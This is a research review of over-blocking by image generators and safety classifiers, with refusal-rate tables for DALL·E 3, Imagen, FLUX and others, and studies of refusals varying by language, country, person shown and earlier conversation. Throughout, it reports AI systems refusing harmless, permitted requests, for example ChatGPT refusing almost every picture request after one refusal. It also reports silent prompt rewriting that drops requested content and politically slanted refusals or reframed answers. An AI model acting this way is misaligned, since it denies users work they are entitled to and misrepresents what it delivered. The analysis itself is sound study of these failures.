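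The researchers had to identify refusals differently for each system. They counted error messages from Imagen 3 and from DALL·E 3's API, black pictures from FLUX1.1 Pro, and typical refusal phrases in ChatGPT's replies. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, they attached the old Stable Diffusion filter and counted the pictures it flagged. They set FLUX to its lowest safety tolerance, its strictest setting, so the results don't show how it behaves by default.

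The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, followed by the average for the harmful prompts:

| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3, API | DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (individuals) | 36.0 | 7.5 | 88.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| Privacy (organisations) | 17.5 | 22.0 | 91.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Copyright | 9.5 | 5.5 | 47.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | 13.0 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
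| Self-harm | 18.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 |
| Sexual content | 68.0 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 62.0 | 7.5 |
| Illegal activities | 48.0 | 42.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 1.5 |
| Unethical or unsafe acts | 19.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Violence | 32.5 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 86.5 | 1.5 |
| **Average, harmless prompts** | 29.1 | 18.5 | 51.7 | 35.9 | 2.0 |
| **Average, harmful prompts** | 48.6 | 57.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 | 3.0 |

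A useful filter should refuse harmful prompts far more often than harmless ones. The DALL·E 3 API did best by this measure, with a gap of 39 percentage points between the two refusal rates. The gap was 25 points for ChatGPT, about 19 for Imagen and FLUX, and one for Stable Diffusion.

FLUX refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3% of those about copyright, which suggests that its filter checks the finished picture for gore or nudity. When a language model rewrote the harmless prompts about illegal activities, ChatGPT's refusal rate fell from 74% to 3% and Imagen's from 48% to 2%, but FLUX's fell only from 72.5% to 46%. FLUX's filter apparently depended less on the prompt's wording, which is consistent with a check on the picture. Rewriting is a poor remedy for over-blocking, though, because only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

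In the illegal activities category, two systems refused a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones: 72.5% against 58.4% for FLUX, and 74% against 67% for ChatGPT. The study suggests that their filters may have critical flaws. A simpler explanation is that these harmless prompts were all ones that Chameleon had refused eight times out of eight, while the harmful versions weren't selected this way. ChatGPT's gap is also small enough to be chance, since the researchers tested it on only 100 prompts of each kind in this category.

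### Does a safer filter have to refuse more?

According to *OVERT*, systems that handle harmful prompts more safely also refuse more harmless ones, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.898. To calculate this correlation, researchers rank the results from lowest to highest on each of the two measures and compare the ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of results. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For harmful prompts, the measure is the share of safe responses, which includes refusals and also pictures that a majority of three automated judges considered safe.

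The study plots 20 points, one for each of five systems in each of four groups of categories. The published rates give a correlation of about 0.91 across such points, so the reported 0.898 probably comes from those rates or very similar data. But many of the points show that a system refuses more prompts on some subjects than on others. FLUX, for instance, refuses many violent prompts, both harmful and harmless, and few copyright prompts of either kind. These differences between subjects raise the correlation, but they don't show that a safer system has to refuse more harmless requests.

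For that, the five systems' averages are the better evidence:

| System | Harmless prompts refused (rank) | Safe responses to harmful prompts (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% (1) | 19.5% (1) |
| DALL·E 3, API | 18.5% (2) | 67.4% (4) |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% (3) | 57.5% (2) |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% (4) | 62.2% (3) |
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | 51.7% (5) | 82.5% (5) |

The squared differences add up to 0 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. With only five systems, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Leaving out Stable Diffusion, which hardly refuses anything, lowers the correlation to 0.40.

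The DALL·E 3 API is the clearest exception to the supposed trade-off, because it refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen and FLUX and still responded safely to more of the harmful ones. On sexual content, most of the extra refusals by FLUX and Imagen did not make them measurably safer. All three responded safely to at least 99.5% of the harmful prompts, but the DALL·E 3 API refused 34% of the harmless ones, FLUX 62% and Imagen 68%.

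The safety scores also depend heavily on whether the judges saw the prompts. Stable Diffusion scored 19.5% when the researchers showed the judges each picture with its prompt, and 70.7% when they showed only the pictures. Many pictures from harmful prompts evidently look innocent on their own, so the scores partly measure what the user asked for.

In any filter that compares a score with a threshold, lowering the threshold can only add blocks, both correct and mistaken, so there is a trade-off between missing harmful content and blocking harmless content. OpenAI's test of GPT-4o showed a similar trade-off for a whole service, with written refusals reducing safety failures but more than doubling over-blocking. A better filter can still improve on both measures. Zhu and colleagues tested detectors for harmful documents and diagrams, and GPT-5.4 recognised 62.6% of 500 harmful pictures when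 given a general safety policy. It recognised 90.8% when told to check several specific conditions for each kind of harm. It flagged none of 200 harmless documents and diagrams either way, so the true false positive rate on such pictures is probably below 1.5%.

### The same generator behind two services

DALL·E 3 refused 7.5% of the harmless prompts about individuals' privacy through the API and 88% through ChatGPT. An app developer who read only the ChatGPT result would have expected far too many refusals from the API. Each percentage measures the image model combined with the service used to reach it, so neither describes the model alone.

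ChatGPT also refused the harmless versions of these prompts almost as often as the harmful ones, 88% versus 93%. The API refused 7.5% of the harmless versions and 55% of the harmful ones.

The study suggests that OpenAI used the same filters in both services but applied a stricter policy in ChatGPT because it has a broad user base. A uniformly stricter policy doesn't fit the results very well, because the two services refused harmless prompts at similar rates for self-harm (9% and 10%) and sexual content (34% and 36.5%). The extra refusals mainly involved prompts about privacy, copyright, illegal activities and unethical acts. A chat model trained not to give out personal information might treat a prompt for a picture of James Bond's driving record as a request for such information. This would explain the privacy results, but the refusal rates alone can't confirm it.

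### Over-blocking in the 2026 tests

Both studies used generators that have since been replaced. Three tests from 2026 give more recent figures, but none reused the earlier prompts.

The best designed of the three studies concerns picture editing. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral edits, such as adjusting the brightness, three were requests to blur or soften sensitive content, and three were requests for something harmful. The safe pictures touched on sensitive subjects such as violence, but OpenAI's moderation service had given them scores close to zero. The researchers also tried 200 everyday photographs unrelated to these subjects.

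| Harmless edit | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused | gpt-image-1-mini refused |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Safe pictures near a forbidden subject | 10.9% | 7.0% |
| Unsafe pictures, request to blur or soften them | 20.2% | 20.5% |

The instructions were identical, so the higher refusal rate for safe pictures near a forbidden subject must come from the pictures. That rate was three times the rate for everyday photographs with Gemini and ten times with gpt-image-1-mini. The study compares the everyday photographs with averages of 14.0% and 11.5%, but those include the unsafe pictures. Both services also refused about one in five requests to make an unsafe picture milder. These refusals are over-blocking only if the policy lets users upload such pictures.

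In the study, Gemini refused more of both the harmless and the harmful edits than gpt-image-1-mini did, which gives some support for a trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. But the amount of over-blocking that came with extra safety varied a lot. gpt-image-1-mini blocked 81.6% of the harmful edits, compared with 7.2% for Alibaba's hosted Qwen editor, but only about seven percentage points more of the harmless ones (11.5% compared with 4.7%).

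A test of stereotypes incidentally produced a much higher rate. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked generators for pictures of everyday scenes without specifying attributes such as race or gender. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of 5,493 requests. The rate was 44.0% in the race category and 29.9% in the religion category. GPT Image 2 returned no picture for only 18 requests, or 0.3%.

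Dai and colleagues call these failures refusals, but some may not have been caused by a filter. One of their prompts asks for a bartender "being described" after taking an order, and another for Persian people "described in terms of" their outlook. In its chat interface, Nano Banana 2 answered some prompts about race and religion in text, possibly because it treated them as requests for a description. Google's error codes could have shown which failures were system-level blocks, but the study reports only that no picture came back.

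In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026) tested AI tools for designing interactive stories. GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. This was probably one refusal in eight requests, since the benchmark has two kinds of still-image task, normally with four versions each. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate would then run from about 2% to 47%, which is too wide to be useful. The same generator refused only 5.4% of the harmful documents and diagrams that Zhu and colleagues requested, so it sometimes refuses harmless pictures even though it drew most of the harmful ones in their test. The benchmark's other reported refusals of harmless prompts came from a text model.

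The older percentages are out of date, and it is unknown whether today's generators would still refuse the nude sculpture or the person with acne. In the newer tests, harmless requests near a sensitive subject still fail more often than ordinary ones. The order of the two largest American providers also hasn't changed. OpenAI's API refused fewer harmless requests than Google's in *OVERT* (18.5% against 29.1%), in the editing test (7.0% against 10.9% for safe pictures near a forbidden subject) and in the stereotype test (0.3% against 21.2%, if the missing pictures count as refusals). Leniency alone doesn't explain the difference, because OpenAI's API also refused more of the harmful prompts in *OVERT*, and GPT Image 2 refused more of the harmful documents and diagrams than any of Google's models. Google refused more harmful requests only in the editing test.

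## The same request in another language, region or session

A service may accept a request in English and refuse it in Chinese, or accept it in a new conversation and refuse it in an old one. Researchers look for such differences by changing the request's language, the country it names, the person it shows or what came before it, while keeping the rest the same. They often change two of these at once, which makes the cause harder to identify.

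### Everyday scenes in 31 settings

Urman and colleagues wrote 280 short prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room", with 20 prompts on each of 14 subjects, including housing, religion, policing and politics. They sent each prompt in English without naming a country, and then in 31 combinations of language and place. For example, they asked in Italian for a living room in Italy. They translated the prompts with Google Translate and had native speakers check them. The full set had 8,960 prompts (280 + 280 × 31) in 15 languages.

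They tested DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. DALL·E 3 never returned a picture for 152 prompts (1.7%), and GPT-Image-1.5 never returned one for 105 (1.2%). Imagen returned one for every prompt. The study's appendix lists this system as Imagen 3, but the methods section gives the full name of an Imagen 4 model.

Almost all of DALL·E 3's refusals concerned politics, and there the settings differed widely:

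| Language and place | Political requests refused by DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese, mainland China | 72% |
| Traditional Chinese, Taiwan | 66% |
| Ukrainian, Ukraine | 52% |
| Russian, Russia | 50% |
| English (US, UK, India, Australia) | under 17% |

These percentages cover only the 20 political prompts in each setting, so they don't mean that DALL·E 3 refused most requests in Chinese. They are probably shares of pictures rather than prompts, because a share of 20 prompts would be a multiple of 5%. The researchers wanted five pictures per prompt, or 100 per setting, and made up to five attempts at each picture, hence the maximum of 25 attempts per prompt. For mainland China, 72 of the 100 pictures were apparently never generated.

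Five pictures from one prompt are nearly repeats, so counting prompts rather than pictures is a safer way to judge whether chance could explain the gap. The 72% rate is about 14 of 20 prompts, and 17% is about 3. By McNemar's test, a gap this large on the same prompts would occur by chance between 0.1% and 1.3% of the time, depending on how many prompts failed in both settings. For Russia, with 10 against 3, the range is about 2% to 9%, which is much less convincing. The four settings also had the highest rates of the 31, so their true rates are probably somewhat lower.

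Most of the prompts GPT-Image refused were about policing and crime, immigration or politics. It refused no more than 20% of the prompts on any of these subjects, and its refusal rates didn't differ much between settings. OpenAI may have corrected the imbalance, though the two systems also work differently. The researchers recorded no refusals from Imagen, but they gave it up to five attempts at each prompt, so it may have refused occasionally.

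### Possible causes of the political refusals

Urman and colleagues changed the language and the country together, so the refusals for mainland China could come from the Chinese text, the mention of China, or both.

Bad translation is one possible cause, but it should also have caused refusals on housing and religion, and there were hardly any. DALL·E 3 translated every prompt into English before generating an image, and a clumsy translation might make a harmless request look worse. The native speakers had checked only the translations out of English. Nobody could check DALL·E 3's own translation of a refused prompt, because the service returns no revised text with a refusal.

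A keyword list might block political words when they appear with certain country names. Taiwan and Ukraine are democracies, so their high rates fit a list of disputed or sensitive places better than a rule about authoritarian governments. But a fixed list applied to the user's own words should always block a given prompt or always allow it. If 72 of 100 pictures failed, at least one prompt must have failed on some attempts and succeeded on others. The list could still have been applied to the rewritten prompt, which varies between attempts.

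A language model that judges or rewrites prompts may also have learned to treat some countries' politics differently. The Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes indirect evidence for this from research published in Nature. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 2, a downloadable language model, further training on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. Nearly 80% of the time, the resulting model answered political questions more favourably to Beijing than the original did. They also put the same questions to GPT-4o in Chinese and English, and the Chinese answer was more favourable in 84% of cases. So language can affect how a model handles politics even if nobody writes a rule about it. The research covered only written answers and did not test whether refusals of pictures follow the same pattern.

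The last possibility is a deliberate policy. OpenAI's old rules for DALL·E 2 restricted political content, but a rule for particular countries would explain why English-speaking countries had so few refusals, while a general rule against politics would not.

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), a study of text models, separates the effect of country from that of language more clearly. Meta's independent Oversight Board had researchers ask ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments or leaders, changing only the target. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish such criticism and 14% of requests about five that don't. Osmonbekov reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for flyers about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests about any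 country.

Some refusals seemed to apply a legal rule. In nearly all its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia, Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. Yet the requests came from Australia, as the Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* explains. Google might have instructed the model to respect such laws, or the model might have learned the connection from its training data. Nicolas Suzor, who wrote about the study for the Board, stresses that the study doesn't establish the cause, according to DCN, a network he belongs to.

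To separate the effect of a prompt's language from that of the country it's about, a researcher could send an image generator versions of each political prompt about China and about Australia, each in both English and Chinese. If the prompts about China fail as often in English as in Chinese, the language isn't responsible. Urman and colleagues' prompts already allow part of this comparison, because they cover five countries in more than one language, such as Ukraine in Ukrainian and Russian.

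The Oversight Board's researchers sent all their prompts from one country, so their results can't show whether a service's filtering depends on the user's location, for example whether it is stricter for users in Bangkok than in Sydney. To test this, researchers would need to send the same prompts from several countries at about the same time.

### Political subjects in Chinese systems

The evidence on Chinese image generators is older and less systematic. In September 2022, journalists tried a demo of Baidu's generator, ERNIE-ViLG. According to MIT Technology Review's *There’s no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI*, the demo blocked the names of Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong and Baidu's own chief executive, as well as the word "revolution". It returned a message that the content didn't meet the relevant rules. The Decoder's *China’s Baidu blocks political content for its image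 AI* adds that prompts mentioning the Chinese flag could also fail.

The journalists found that the demonstration accepted "government" but blocked "British government", and accepted "democracy" but blocked "democracy Middle East". A list of single forbidden words would explain this only if it included "British" and "Middle East", so the filter probably used a list of combinations or a model that classified the whole prompt. The blocks on leaders' names and on Baidu's chief executive are hard to explain unless someone chose them deliberately. The test doesn't give refusal rates, and it is too old to describe Chinese generators in 2026.

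Pan and Xu, in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, put 145 political questions to text models developed in China and elsewhere. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but refusal rates differed more between the two groups of models than between the two languages. The gap between the groups shrank on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology alone is unlikely to explain it.

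*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested how models handle requests for political influence material. The Chinese company Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China with a content-filter error. These refusals were system-level, so they can't be explained by what the company's model, Kimi K3, learned in training. A test of Chinese image generators could easily record such errors too.

Refusals may be becoming a less useful sign of political filtering. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that describe pictures in words. They counted refusals separately from answers that present the official Chinese account, such as describing the 1989 photograph of a man facing tanks as a military parade. Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell and such answers became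 more common, so counting only refusals would have made the models look more open. The generations also differed in size and design, however. Asking in Chinese rather than English roughly tripled the odds of an answer that followed the official account. If 10% of a model's English answers did so, tripled odds would mean that 25% of its Chinese answers did.

### Rewritten requests

An image generator can similarly change a request before it draws anything. Urman and colleagues asked DALL·E 3 for "an opposition politician in Australia". The service dropped the word "opposition", changing the request to "a generic politician in Australia, with neutral features", and added the Sydney Opera House and a koala. A researcher counting refusals would still record this request as a success.

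Rewriting a prompt has the same effect as filtering it when the rewrite removes something the user asked for, whatever the company intended. Suppose one service refuses 30 of 100 political requests and draws the other 70 as asked. Another refuses 5 and removes the political content from 40 more. The second refuses far fewer requests but draws only 55 as asked.

If the service returns the revised prompt, a researcher can save it with the original, list the missing words and check whether other words convey their meaning. The researcher also needs to check the picture, because the generator may ignore part of the revised text or restore a detail by chance. In the Australian example, the revised text is much better evidence than the picture, since nothing about a politician's face or suit shows which party is in power.

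Urman and colleagues mainly measured what the services added to prompts. For Finland, all three added snow and pine trees to prompts on all sorts of subjects. The researchers also ran the original and revised prompts through two downloadable generators and compared the pictures, using terms typical of four English-speaking settings. In each generator, 13 to 15 of these terms were significantly more common in pictures from the revised prompts, and only one or two were less common. This is strong evidence that rewriting changes pictures, but it doesn't measure filtering, because a political word like "opposition" is unlikely to be among terms chosen for their cultural associations. The researchers have published the revised prompts, so someone else could count the words that the rewriting removed.

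The services usually return revised prompts through an API but not on their websites, where most ordinary users would need them. OpenAI's GPT-Image also lets developers choose the language model that rewrites prompts. Urman and colleagues chose GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, and a different model might remove different things.

### Requests that differ in the person shown

Researchers have to design paired requests about people carefully, because the changed word may alter more than the person's identity. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) took 1,002 computer-generated faces and asked two services to edit each one in eight ways, to make the person look Asian, Black, Hispanic or White, and either gay or straight. If a service refused, the researchers tried up to five times.

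OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini refused 1,896 of the 8,016 requests (24%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused five. The OpenAI model refused more often when the request said "gay" than "straight", and more often for Asian and Hispanic than for Black and White. With the same instructions, its refusal rate ranged from 17% to 30% depending on which collection the faces came from.

These differences show that the filter responds to wording, but they are weak evidence of a bias against gay or Asian users. A company could reasonably want to refuse a request to make someone "look gay" because it asks for a stereotype. But "look straight" relies on stereotypes too, so treating the two requests differently is still inconsistent. A fairer test of everyday use would compare requests for a gay couple and a straight couple cooking dinner.

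The same request to gpt-image-1-mini sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. Datta and colleagues conclude that Gemini was more consistent, which is true but not very informative, because Gemini accepted almost every request and its results could not vary much.

*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) offers only a roughly paired comparison by gender. It gave Stable Diffusion 4,614 captions of real photographs. Women appeared in 35% of those photographs but accounted for 52% of the generated pictures that the safety filter flagged, so captions of women led to a flagged picture about twice as often as the others. The captions also differed in other ways, and the generator may have drawn women with less clothing. However, Leu and colleagues' tests on harmless photographs, which involved no generator, suggest that the filter caused at least part of the difference. The 2023 study found no clear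 differences by age, skin tone or ethnicity.

Dai and colleagues report that Nano Banana 2 failed three times to return a picture for a neutral prompt about Bangladesh's social environment toward women. They blame the combination of a demographic word and a request for a description. Paired tests could check this by changing the original prompt in two ways, once to replace "Bangladesh" with "Norway" and once to ask for a street scene in Bangladesh instead. If only the street scene prompt returned a picture, the country's name would not be the problem.

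### After an earlier refusal

A user's earlier requests can matter more than the language or the person shown. DeVilling (2026), in *The Violation State*, ran 40 conversations by hand on ChatGPT's website on 14 November 2025. In 30 of them, he uploaded a watermarked photograph from a property listing and asked ChatGPT to remove the watermark, then asked for a clean recreation of the room. ChatGPT refused both requests. He then asked for four harmless pictures: a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup. The other ten conversations began with the harmless requests.

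ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 harmless requests that followed the watermark refusals, and none of the 40 made in fresh conversations. It refused the request for a coffee cup all 30 times. Each conversation ended with a request for a short computer program, which always succeeded, so the effect was limited to pictures.

The four requests in one conversation aren't independent, but the result is just as clear if each conversation counts once. All 30 conversations with an earlier refusal contained at least one more refusal, and none of the ten fresh conversations contained any. A split this complete would happen by chance about once in 850 million times.

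The cause is less certain, because the fresh conversations lacked both the refusal and the uploaded photograph, and either could be responsible for the blocks. DeVilling suggests that the service may mark the whole conversation after a violation, or that the filter may process the earlier messages along with the new request and misclassify it. The four successes fit the second explanation slightly better, since a mark on the conversation should block every later request. In 13 conversations, ChatGPT's replies attributed the block to the earlier requests, but a chat model may not have access to the reason a separate filter blocked a picture. A third group of conversations, in which the user uploads an ordinary photograph and ChatGPT edits it without refusing, would show whether a photograph alone is enough to cause the blocks.

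DeVilling also reports that the effect didn't fade within about ten minutes. This part of the study is weaker because the refusals in his three time periods add up to 117 instead of 116, and he says he didn't record times systematically in the first 20 conversations.

An auditor who sends many prompts in one conversation could measure a refusal rate that is far too high. Suppose a service refuses 5% of prompts in fresh conversations, but refuses 97% of the prompts that follow a refusal in the same conversation. In a conversation of 20 prompts, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and an average of about 7.2 prompts follow the first refusal. The expected number of refusals is 0.64 + 0.97 × 7.2 = 7.6, so the measured rate would be 38%. The order of the prompts would also distort comparisons between subjects. If the political prompts came after the nude ones, the service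 would appear to filter politics heavily. An auditor can avoid both problems by starting a new conversation for every prompt or by sending each prompt through an API without any earlier messages.

Starting each test in a new conversation also hides the effect that DeVilling found, so an auditor who wants to know what users experience has to test some longer conversations as well. His results apply to ChatGPT's website on one day. They show that a user could lose the ability to make pictures for the rest of a conversation, but not that OpenAI's API or Google's services behave the same way. DALL·E 3's refusal rates were very different through the API and ChatGPT, which is a good reason not to assume that they do. Sending the same sequence of messages through an API that keeps the conversation would help show whether the effect comes from the earlier messages or from something specific to the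 website.

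## Testing image classifiers on labelled pictures

Researchers can give pictures directly to an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) to test it separately from the prompt check, any prompt rewriting and the earlier conversation. They have people label each picture as harmful or harmless, run the classifier on the whole set, and compare its results with the labels. Because they can also see the pictures it flags, they can count both the harmful pictures it misses and the harmless ones it flags.

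The method works only for classifiers that outsiders can download or pay to use. Most of these are moderation products for websites and apps, and an image generator may use a different filter.

### High precision with low recall

In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) tested three image classifiers: OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Rekognition and Google's downloadable ShieldGemma 2. They used 1,500 pictures from five downloadable generators. Eight people rated the pictures for sexual content, violence, self-harm, hate and stereotypes, with at least four votes per picture. The ratings were safe, mild, moderate and extreme. For their main results, the researchers counted everything from mild upwards as harmful.

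The published percentages for OpenAI's tool and sexual content correspond to these counts:

| | Tool flagged it | Tool didn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| People judged it sexual | 56 | 128 |
| People judged it not sexual | 1 | 1,315 |

The precision is 56/57, or 98%, and the recall is 56/184, or 30%. The tool classified 91% of the pictures correctly, only slightly more than the 88% that a tool that never flagged anything would have classified correctly.

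A service that relied on OpenAI's tool would wrongly withhold almost no pictures, but it would show users 128 of the 184 sexual ones. Rekognition caught 130 of the 184, 74 more than OpenAI's tool, but it also flagged 71 pictures that people had judged not sexual, 70 more than OpenAI's tool.

The researchers used a threshold of 0.5 for all three products. To find out how much depends on that choice, they also calculated the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which doesn't depend on any one threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. OpenAI's tool reached 0.92 for sexual content and 0.95 for self-harm, although it caught only 15% of the self-harm pictures at the 0.5 threshold. Since it usually scores harmful pictures higher than harmless ones,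 a lower threshold would catch many more of the self-harm pictures.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that the products' weaknesses persist at every threshold. That is too harsh a judgment of OpenAI's scores for sex and self-harm, but it is right for stereotypes, where all three products had an AUC just below 0.5.

### Results for other kinds of harm

This table gives precision, then recall. The number of harmful pictures is calculated from the published percentages, and one picture can count in several rows.

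| Kind of harm | Harmful pictures | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence or gore | 516 | 93% / 69% | 94% / 63% | 59% / 37% |
| Sexual content | 184 | 98% / 30% | 65% / 71% | 10% / 20% |
| Self-harm | 94 | 93% / 15% | 18% / 65% | 9% / 59% |
| Hate | 234 | 4% / 4% | 100% / 7% | 22% / 56% |
| Stereotypes | 183 | 5% / 8% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 32% |

OpenAI's tool and Rekognition did best on violence. Rekognition flagged only 16 pictures for hate, all correctly, and missed the other 218 hateful pictures.

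Neither OpenAI's tool, which checks only text for hate, nor ShieldGemma 2 has a category for hateful or stereotyping pictures. The researchers therefore used each tool's highest score in any other category, to see whether it would flag a hateful picture for some other reason. The precision figures in those rows are nearly meaningless, because a picture correctly flagged as gory counts as a mistake if it isn't also hateful.

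The numbers don't quite fit this description either. OpenAI's tool flagged about 379 pictures for violence alone. The hate and stereotype rows should show at least as many, since they are described as using the highest score from any category, but they show only about 286. The 4% recall for hate may therefore be too low. The missing category is stronger evidence of a gap in coverage than that percentage.

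The self-harm row has a similar complication, because people saw violence in 72% of the pictures made from self-harm prompts. If OpenAI's tool flags such a picture as violent, a service would withhold it even if its self-harm score was low. The tool would then stop more self-harm pictures than the 15% suggests.

The study also found that 89.2% of pictures generated from gore prompts showed violence, and 47.6% of those from sexual prompts showed sexual content. The researchers had switched off all external filters, so these percentages measure what the models can produce, not what a filter would have missed. Two of the five generators were also community versions promoted as able to make explicit pictures.

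### Real and generated pictures

Two years earlier, Qu and colleagues had tested a wider range of classifiers with *UnsafeBench*. To build it, they searched a collection of web pictures and a gallery of pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion, using 158 search terms based on OpenAI's eleven forbidden categories. The final set has 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe pictures. They tested five conventional classifiers, including the filter that shipped with Stable Diffusion, and three general models that can describe pictures in words. Most of the conventional classifiers covered only a few of the categories.

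The best overall was GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts pictures. Its F1 score was 0.712 on real pictures and 0.707 on generated ones, which suggests that the source made no difference. The separate categories tell another story:

| Category | F1, real pictures | F1, generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Violence | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Political | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Shocking | 0.72 | 0.88 |
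| Deception | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Hate | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Spam | 0.72 | 0.17 |

Large gains in some categories cancelled out large losses in others. Part of this may come from the share of test pictures that are unsafe, which affects F1, rather than from how well the model recognises the content. A classifier that catches 80% of unsafe pictures and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones has an F1 of 0.80 if half the pictures are unsafe, but only 0.44 if a tenth are. If the two sources had different shares of unsafe pictures in a category, their F1 scores would differ even if the classifier treated both sources alike.

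The conventional classifiers provide better evidence that training matters. NudeNet and NSFW Detector, both trained on real pictures, were worse at finding sexual content in generated pictures than in real ones (NudeNet scored 0.60 versus 0.65, and NSFW Detector 0.68 versus 0.78). MultiHeaded, trained only on generated pictures, did better on generated pictures (0.82 versus 0.69).

Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the misclassified pictures were painted or drawn scenes, and many were grids of four or nine small pictures. To test whether these features caused the errors, they took real pictures that three classifiers had identified correctly and made painted and grid versions of them. They discarded versions whose content had changed, which left 17 originals and 153 variations. Accuracy generally fell as the painted style became stronger or the grid had more parts. The sample is small,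 but the test changes one feature at a time, which a comparison of two collections can't do. The researchers also found that tiny deliberate changes to a picture can make most of these classifiers mislabel it.

Whether a missed painting is an error depends on the policy. Qu and colleagues treat a forbidden scene as equally unsafe in any style, but acknowledge that this is an open question. A service that allows classical nudes would count some of these misses as correct decisions.

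Hate was hard for every classifier that covered it. GPT-4V, a general model, missed only 14% of the hateful pictures but wrongly flagged 43% of the safe ones. Q16, the best conventional classifier for hate, missed 31% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones. Fifty-eight hateful pictures got past both, including some that showed Nazi symbols as tattoos.

GPT-4V also did better when the researchers included the definition of the category in its instructions, with an overall F1 of 0.68 or 0.71, compared with 0.61 when they simply asked whether a picture was safe. Checking 1,000 pictures took about 50 minutes and cost about $20. At that price, checking the 4 billion pictures that people make with OpenAI's tools each week would cost $80 million. Prices have probably fallen since, but cost may be one reason for services to prefer small, specialised classifiers.

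### ShieldGemma 2 in four tests

ShieldGemma 2 is one of these smaller classifiers. Google built it on its Gemma 3 model and trained it to apply three policies, on sexually explicit content, violence and gore, and dangerous content such as instructions for making weapons. A developer can also write a different policy in plain words. Google's ShieldGemma Team (2025), in *ShieldGemma 2*, reported excellent results, but other tests found much weaker ones:

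| Test pictures | F1, sexual content | F1, violence |
|---|---|---|
| Google's own generated pictures | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| *UnsafeBench*, relabelled by Google | 0.64 | not reported |
| *UnsafeBench*, outside test | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| CERTH pictures | 0.13 | 0.46 |

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) report the outside test in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. They also found an F1 of only 0.24 for hate and 0.15 for self-harm. The CERTH scores in the last row follow from the precision and recall given above.

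Google's own pictures were probably the easiest for the classifier. Google made them with an internal system for generating test pictures, and had used a similar system to make some of the training pictures. Between 32% and 67% of them violated the policy, far more than in everyday use. For violence, a precision of 80% and a recall of 90% imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless pictures. If only 1% of the pictures were violent, its precision would drop to about 8%.

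ShieldGemma 2's result for sexual content in the CERTH test is suspiciously bad. The AUC was 0.50, and the precision of 10% was below the share of sexual pictures in the set (12%), so choosing pictures at random would have worked slightly better. The AUC hardly changed when the researchers counted mild pictures as safe, so a narrower definition of sexual content doesn't explain the result. Since ShieldGemma 2 did far better in the other three tests, the CERTH researchers may have made a mistake in running it or in matching its categories to their own, and the test needs repeating before anyone relies on this result.

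When Google relabelled 603 pictures selected from *UnsafeBench* under its own policies, the number of violations fell so sharply that the team didn't report F1 for violence or dangerous content. It instead reported the share of harmless pictures that each classifier didn't flag. For violence, this was 95.9% for ShieldGemma 2 and 62.5% for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Google's policies evidently allow some of the pictures that Qu and colleagues had labelled as violence, so a classifier that followed those policies correctly would lose points on the original labels.

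### The same picture under different policies

Piao and colleagues had people label the same pictures under five policies. The share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which prohibited even a kiss. Because the policy determines which pictures count as unsafe, a recall figure is incomplete without the policy used for labelling.

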